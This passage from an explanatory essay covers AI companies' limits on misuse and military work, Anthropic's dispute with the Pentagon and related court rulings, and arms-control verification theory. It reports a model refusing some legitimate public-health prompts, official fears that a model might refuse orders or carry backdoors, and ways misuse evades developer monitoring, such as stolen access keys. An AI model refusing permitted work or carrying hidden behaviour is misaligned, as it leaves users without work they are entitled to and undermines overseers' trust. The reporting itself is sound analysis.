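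- Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other people could (heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*).
- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence, as The Stack reported.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately. He said that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, and that without Claude the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The true rate was often several per second.

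Most of these criticisms concern how new or autonomous the attack was. They cast less doubt on the claim that customers broke the usage policy and Anthropic closed their accounts, though outsiders must also take much of that on trust. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it gains if people think hosting is safer, while LeCun's employer had the opposite interest. But Anthropic was also admitting that spies had used its product successfully.

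### What each kind of release allows

| | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer learns of misuse | Publications, reporters or informants | These, plus its own monitoring |
| What it can do about a user | Object or sue | Close the account |
| What it can fix after release | Later versions only | The model that every customer uses |
| What users get | Privacy, and a model nobody can withdraw | Access on the developer's terms |

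Developers that host their models can try to enforce their rules, but some misuse still gets through. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how many violators it missed. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had by then adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. Anyone can also download software that automates much of the same work. Account bans do little against attackers who use another customer's credentials. One criminal group stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

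Monitoring may also push careful attackers away from hosted models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would have done better to build its own system, and she wondered whether the 2025 group had wanted Anthropic to notice. If she is right that secretive groups avoid hosted models, developers will mostly catch groups that are careless or do not mind exposure.

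A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic can close the accounts used to collect the answers, but it cannot monitor or switch off a model that someone else has trained on them.

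## AI companies' limits on military use, 2014 to 2026

An army can buy access to a commercial AI model if the developer's rules allow military work, so it rarely needs to steal or copy one. Several leading developers once ruled out some or all military work, but by 2026 nearly all of them were selling to the American military. Anthropic was also selling to the military but refused to allow two uses, and the government responded by labelling the company a security risk.

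### DeepMind's condition of sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says the sale agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a researcher who left the company in June 2026, quotes these words in the article *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, published that July.

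The agreement itself is not public, so outsiders cannot check its exact wording or any exceptions. But Hassabis described the restriction long before it became controversial. About two years after the sale he told an audience that DeepMind and Google had already ruled out "military or intelligence applications", according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*

*不得用於軍事用途、控制權被削弱…Google吞下顧慮收購DeepMind都因他*, an extract published in Chinese from Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, describes how Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman insisted on a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and on an ethics board with outside members. Google's negotiator, a lawyer named Don Harrison, disliked the ban. He doubted that a company could sign a contract that stopped it from earning as much as possible for its shareholders, and he feared that the shareholders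 would sue. Google's founders shared his doubts at first, but they gave way because they wanted Hassabis as well as his company.

Hassabis therefore had the most bargaining power just before he sold DeepMind. Afterwards, Google owned the company to which it had made the promise, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its parent.

In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. By April 2025 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli armed forces, among others. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* concluded that the 2014 pledge "is no more".

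### Two promises in 2018

Google made its next promise under pressure from its staff. The company was supplying the US Defense Department with AI to analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*. Google let the contract lapse, and in 2018 it published principles that included a list of "applications we will not pursue". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly told staff he hoped the principles would stand "the test of time".

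Google's list ruled out weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone to do so. Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" also left a loophole like that of "sole object" in the 1899 gas declaration. Nobody builds a general-purpose model mainly to injure people, so the clause could restrict only particular implementations of one.

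The other promise was a pledge published in July 2018 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, while governments were discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Signatories said they would "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed as individuals. The pledge was narrower than the 2014 condition because it covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human control. But it was public, and it did not depend on a product's principal purpose.

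### How Google and OpenAI changed their rules

| Rule | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, changed in January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Customers may not use the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Google's principles on weapons, changed in February 2025 | No technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
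| Google's principles on surveillance, changed in February 2025 | No surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No separate rule, but a general reference to "international law and human rights" |

OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" without announcing it, and the journalist Sam Biddle reported the change in The Intercept on 12 January 2024. A spokesman said that OpenAI had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as not harming others. Days later Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, gave a more specific reason. She said many people had thought the old rule forbade things like OpenAI's work with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools and its discussions about preventing suicide among veterans.

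Those examples are a fair argument against a blanket ban, but OpenAI could have made exceptions for them and kept the rest of the ban. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who assesses the safety of AI systems, told Biddle that the old policy had clearly ruled out military use, while the new one stressed legality and flexibility. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, said the new wording was vague and raised questions about enforcement. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help the arms company Anduril improve systems that defend against drones. It said the work was defensive and that its policies allowed it.

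Google gave different reasons. In a blog post on 4 February 2025, Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Hassabis told Axios in an interview (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025) that the benefits of any project would still "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm", and that the company's values and intent had not changed.

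Google's first reason is partly convincing, because it is harder to list forbidden applications for a model that does thousands of things than for a drone-footage contract. But a company can restrict how customers use a general-purpose product, and OpenAI's policy still banned weapons. Google's argument about democracies explains why it wanted to help their armed forces, but not why that help required dropping a rule against technologies meant to injure people, unless Google expected some of its work to come close to breaking that rule.

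Google did not mention in its blog post what it had removed, and The Washington Post drew attention to the missing list. Turner also objects to a later interview in which Hassabis claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles". A charitable reading is that Hassabis meant the values behind the rules had not changed, but customers and employees could check only the rules.

Google and OpenAI withdrew their limits openly, in that anyone could compare the old and new pages. Neither company gave the public advance notice, whereas a government leaving the 1899 declaration would have had to give notice first. Meta had also relaxed its rules by then, opening its Llama models to American defence agencies.

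### Scoring promises to the White House

AI companies have also made promises about subjects other than military use. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect their parameters from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

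Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke each commitment into a list of criteria, then checked each company's public statements and documents for evidence that it had met them. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

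The study measured what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would score badly. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons not to describe every precaution, though they could still publish an auditor's conclusion. The researchers also had to decide what vague commitments required. Some commitments applied only to models more powerful than any available in mid-2023, and several signatories did not make such models. A company could therefore score low without having broken a promise, or score high partly because it communicates well.

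Even so, judging by the scores, outsiders could confirm little about promises that companies had made publicly to a government. None of the eight commitments limited military use, and they are separate from the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

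Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. A promise to pause matters most when the company has the most to lose by pausing, and under the new terms Anthropic would be least likely to pause then. Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, announcing the change and explaining it.

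On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the Pentagon, refusing to give up two other limits. There is no good evidence that the two decisions were connected.

### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also provided for the companies and the military to share information.

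Anthropic had accepted a great deal of military work. Its history with the Pentagon is unusually well documented because the two sides later went to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out many undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

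These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the limits. At first the limits did not worry the Pentagon, which cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

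Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei also met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had not raised them and no supplier would have a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

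The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the other that it was essential to them.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced in a post that military contractors were barred from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

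### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to everyone. OpenAI claimed that the contract protected the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and said it would keep its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances.

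OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allowed all lawful uses. In the part OpenAI published, the limit on directing autonomous weapons applied "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Officials could therefore relax the limit by changing their own policy, unless another part of the contract ties it to the policy in force at signing. The Pentagon's policy, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons altogether. After criticism, OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a memo that soon leaked, Amodei had told Anthropic staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

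Google reached a deal in April for classified use of its Gemini models, on terms reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The contract says that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but that Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions (Free Press Journal, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). A statement that a system is not intended for a use is weaker than a promise by the buyer not to use it that way. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI accepted similar terms, which left Anthropic as the only major AI developer to refuse (Fortune, 2026).

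Turner had tried to stop Google's deal. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight. About 600 employees signed a petition against classified work. Turner argues that the contract appears to break the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and that Hassabis and Dean should have explained how the contract was consistent with the pledge, renounced the pledge or resigned. In August he added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) saying that Dean had since left Google and honoured his pledge.

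Whether DeepMind broke the pledge depends on what "support" means. There is no public evidence that the military has used Gemini in a weapon that selects its own targets, and the contract has wording about human oversight, but Google gave up the power to prevent such use. According to the International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that the company seemed to see little of how the Pentagon uses its models. If he is right, Google could not tell whether it was supporting such weapons, and it would be hard for a signatory to be sure of keeping the pledge.

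Hassabis has defended staying involved. He told his biographer that he first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but decided that he would have more influence if he took part in decisions. Turner replies that Hassabis's involvement produced no binding limits in the Pentagon contract, but accepts that he may have averted something worse.

### Whether the military could rely on Claude

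The government's most practical argument was that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Developers train models like Claude to decline some requests but cannot predict every refusal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result, but a commander could not wait for such a fix during an operation.

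Michael made broader claims in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that Claude might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also argued that Anthropic had become less trustworthy during the negotiations. According to Michael, its leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation that the existing terms allowed.

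In the California case, the government backed away from its claim about remote control after Anthropic showed that it hands over a fixed model, which it then cannot access, alter or shut down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to examine. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about.

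The worry about refusals was harder to answer, because a model can refuse without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Testing would catch many refusals but probably not all. The same is true of other companies' models, though the government could reply that those companies had not insisted on forbidding particular military uses.

Anthropic made its own argument about reliability, saying that Claude was not dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that using it for mass surveillance could collect more information about Americans than an operator intended. This argument is compatible with the government's, because a model that makes unpredictable mistakes could attack someone it should not or fail to act when it should.

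### Who decides what is lawful

The government's other argument was about authority. Voters, Congress and the courts can hold officials to account for how they fight a war, but they did not choose Anthropic's managers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces uncertainty in its operations when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Suppliers' limits also create a practical difficulty, because a military system may combine products from many suppliers, each with its own rules. Linux distributors had the same difficulty with moral conditions in software licences.

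Michael extended this argument to contractors. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who was in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers". These restrictions go beyond the two that Anthropic kept in its talks with the Pentagon. He may have meant the company's commercial terms, which are stricter and could matter to a contractor that buys Claude for its own use.

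Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He complained that the law had not caught up with AI. Government agencies can legally buy many records of Americans' movements and web browsing, for example, under rules written when nobody could analyse so much data. AI could combine those records into detailed profiles of millions of people.

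The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it little in practice. But under a lawful-use clause, the government decides what the law allows in secret operations that courts may never review. Anthropic's contractual limits would have given Americans a second safeguard, although a weak one, since the company could not see whether the military was complying.

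The government had a good case for not buying a product whose terms it disliked, and Anthropic did not really contest this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The lawsuits were about whether the government could do more than stop buying from Anthropic.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently.

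| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
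| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down in August 2026 | Designation upheld in September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had issued an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating its First Amendment right to free speech. The evidence included the hostile posts of 27 February and the Pentagon's continued interest in a contract. Government agencies were also working with the company on Mythos, its newest cybersecurity model.

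Lin blocked Trump's ban across the federal government and Hegseth's order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude and said it was free to choose another supplier. She also rejected a separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

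The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

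On 25 September the court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating its design. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing a military operation to fail.

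The majority also accepted Hegseth's view that a complete break was more practical than reviewing each system that used Claude. It found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract terms. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives a fuller account of this reasoning.

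Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because the words around it describe sabotage and malice. She said a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review partly shares her concern, suggesting that a software company might count as a risk merely because it could cut off a customer who had not paid.

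The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the wording of the laws. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which refers to an adversary, but the judges disagreed about why the government acted. The contract dispute adequately explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. It poorly explains the order that told contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, including unrelated business, and Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for that order.

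The majority's reasoning also fits the two disputed limits poorly. Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, while Lin found that the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were purely contractual. The majority could answer that the law covers future risks, and that a company strongly opposed to these uses might train its next model to refuse them. Any supplier with similar limits cannot enforce them on a classified network if they are only in a contract, but the government may treat them as manipulation if the supplier builds them into the model.

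Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

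Until it does, military contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, although they can use it elsewhere and civilian agencies can still buy it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public on 19 November. The company still refuses to license the two uses. Nobody outside the government can say whether the military respected those limits while it had Claude. According to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

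## Why pledges fail and why some hold

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use under heavy government pressure, while Google gave up its list of forbidden applications without facing any comparable threat, so no single explanation covers both. Most of the earlier failures involved at least one of six things: loose wording, secret diversion, rivalry, a change of owner or government, state pressure, and the technology's spread to people who had never made the promise.

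### Six ways to fail

Loose wording rarely gives anyone a reason to break a promise, but it makes a breach easier to defend. Germany used gas cylinders in 1915 because it was short of shells, and its lawyers cited loopholes in the 1899 declaration afterwards. India relied on the word "peaceful" both before and after its 1974 test. Tighter wording would have removed India's argument, but probably not its wish for a bomb. Italy broke the much clearer Geneva Protocol seven years after ratifying it.

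Wording also affects whether people can follow a rule. In an arms control study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth found that bans on a whole weapon have usually held better than rules that allow some uses and forbid others. A 1980 agreement let armies lay landmines near towns if they marked the minefields or placed them close to an enemy target. Many armies ignored these rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines outright, and according to CNAS, states have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million. This comparison slightly overstates how well simple bans work, because the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty.

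A pledge is easiest to break in secret when permitted work provides cover. The Soviet Union used vaccine plants to hide germ weapons work, and Iraq enriched uranium at a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. Insiders exposed much of what the inspectors missed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the discovery of most of Iraq's germ weapons programme to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, although UN inspectors had already noticed suspicious imports of bacterial nutrient.

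Rivalry makes it harder to keep a promise alone. Most of the great powers declined to renew the ban on bombing from balloons once aircraft looked useful, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors would have carried on. But rivalry can also help a promise last if both sides make it. Each superpower accepted a demilitarised Antarctica partly to keep the other out, and European armies with large stocks of gas did not use it on each other in the Second World War.

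A new owner or government may not want to keep its predecessor's promise. DeepMind's ban on military use did not last under Google's ownership. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. But a promise can also fail without a change of leadership. Google dropped its 2018 weapons principles under the chief executive who had introduced them. New leadership can also help, as when Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet germ programme and Syria's new authorities invited inspectors in.

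States can also directly pressure whoever made the pledge. Eisaku Sato secretly compromised Japan's third non-nuclear principle because he wanted the United States to return Okinawa. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost business, but the Pentagon still got much of what it wanted because other suppliers accepted them.

Finally, a promise cannot restrain people who never made it. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither had joined. Chinese military researchers adapted Llama without having made any promise that Meta could enforce. These cases differ in how hard the technology is to obtain. CNAS attributes much of the treaty's success to the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon, and notes that a 1987 agreement among exporters of missile technology has struggled with the rapid spread of drones.

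### A simple model of compliance

These mechanisms fit into a simple calculation. A party that cares only about costs and benefits keeps its word when

*gain from breaking it < chance of timely detection × loss if detected*

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a government would gain 10 by breaking a promise and lose 40 if caught. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the expected loss is 10, which equals the gain, so the government does better to comply only if the chance is higher. If the gain were 50, even certain detection would not be enough to deter it, and other governments would have to find a larger penalty or make the forbidden thing less attractive.

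"Timely" means early enough for others to respond before the breach achieves its purpose. If their response cancels the gain as well as imposing the loss, the party compares a gain of 10 if it escapes detection with a loss of 40 if it is caught. The chance of detection then needs to exceed only 20 per cent to deter a breach.

Each mechanism changes part of the calculation. Elastic wording reduces the loss from breaking a promise, because the party can deny that it broke anything. Diversion lowers the chance of detection, and rivalry usually raises the gain. A new owner or government may value the gain and the expected loss differently. State pressure makes keeping the promise less attractive, which has the same effect as a larger gain from breaking it.

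As a technology spreads, more holders have to comply with a pledge for it to hold. If 100 holders each comply with probability 0.99, and each decides independently, the probability that all of them comply is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With ten holders it would be about 0.90. For 100 holders to reach 0.90, each would have to comply with probability 0.999. How much this matters depends on how much harm one violator can do. An army that misuses tear gas does limited harm, while a laboratory that releases a contagious germ could cause an epidemic.

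The assumption that holders act independently is often wrong. One breach can make others more likely, as when India's test strengthened Pakistan's decision to seek a bomb. Holders who fear the same inspectors may also all comply, which would make the probability of full compliance higher than 0.37.

The model also assumes that detection leads to a penalty. If only half of detected breaches led to one, the expected loss from being caught would fall from 40 to 20, and the required chance of detection would double to 50 per cent. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank whose paper is sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The American response to India in 1974 fits that description, since officials held back partly to protect talks about another reactor. The United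 States did act against Russia over missiles, but slowly. According to CNAS, evidence that Russia had tested missiles banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty emerged in 2012. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

This account leaves out several other factors. Leaders misjudge the odds, and the officials who carry out a policy may want something different from the leaders who promised it. An inspector may accuse an honest party by mistake, which makes honesty less rewarding. A party can also withdraw openly instead of cheating, and some people keep promises because they think they should.

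### Telling military from civilian uses

The chance of detection depends heavily on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a dual-use technology, its distinguishability and its integration, shape the agreements states can reach about it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely to tell military from civilian use. When integration is high, a close look reveals more about other weapons and industries. An agreement becomes very difficult when states need intrusive inspections but cannot risk revealing what inspectors would learn.

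They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution, from machine guns and torpedoes to drones and cyber weapons. They judged distinguishability by a technology's physical appearance, whether military and civilian versions develop along separate paths, how each version is deployed, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted. They judged integration by how many tasks depend on the technology and how cheaply people can adopt it, assessing armed forces and the civilian economy separately. They rated each feature high or low. Because some technologies changed category over time, the 24 technologies produced 29 episodes.

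| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970. Few technical obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with limited inspection or none. |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements possible with close inspection or a narrow ban. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

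Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". Space technology entered it during the 1970s, when spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair them could also sabotage them. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to check a ban could reveal too much about other American satellites.

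Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but the technology is more separate from the rest of a country's military, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about its tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Americans in 1967, they worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the nuclear industry but did not mention a wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

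Vaynman and Volpe chose their cases carefully. They left out semiconductors, electricity and engines because these are not weapons in themselves. Most such technologies are widely used, their military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and no arms control treaty limits them. Including them would have seemed to support the theory, even though states had little reason to ban electricity in the first place.

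Some episodes fit the theory less neatly. States reached no agreement on early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, although both fall in a group where agreement should be possible. Vaynman and Volpe count these cases as neutral because other factors made limits unattractive. They also count airships, railcars and torpedoes as neutral because victors imposed those limits on defeated countries. The one treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support because it lacks adequate verification. This is reasonable because the theory is about the design of agreements, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. If a missing treaty and a weak treaty both count as support, only a well-verified one could count against it. CNAS rates the same convention as generally successful, with some exceptions.

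Long-range rockets show how hard it is to isolate the effect of technology. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Jane Vaynman has co-written two explanations of the change. With Coe, she attributed it to better spy satellites. With Volpe, she later argued that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because armies had moved missiles into underground silos while space rockets still launched from large, well-known sites. A 1971 American intelligence estimate emphasised these physical differences, which favours the later explanation, but analysts also needed satellites good enough to see them.

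### When inspection exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman developed the other half of this argument, about the danger of being inspected, in a formal model. One state may secretly try to arm, and another monitors it. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Everyone can see a success, while monitoring detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, an agreement deters cheating if

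*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k*

The term in brackets is the chance of detecting cheating. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. It is therefore the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and later take away. *W* is how much better off a cheating state would be with new weapons than if it were caught and punished.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 5 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing weapons worth 100. Cheating is then worth 15 on average. If the agreement saves the state 30, the chance of detection must be at least 50 per cent to deter it. Success would reveal the cheating 20 per cent of the time, so monitoring must detect at least 37.5 per cent of failed attempts. In this model, a state caught cheating mainly loses the benefits of the agreement, so an agreement that gives a state little does little to deter it.

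More monitoring makes cheating riskier, but it may also help the monitoring state plan an attack. If inspectors who could detect 30 per cent of failed attempts to cheat would already learn enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection had no such side effect, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Their result assumes that monitoring can be made nearly perfect, which is more plausible for warships than for flasks of bacteria.

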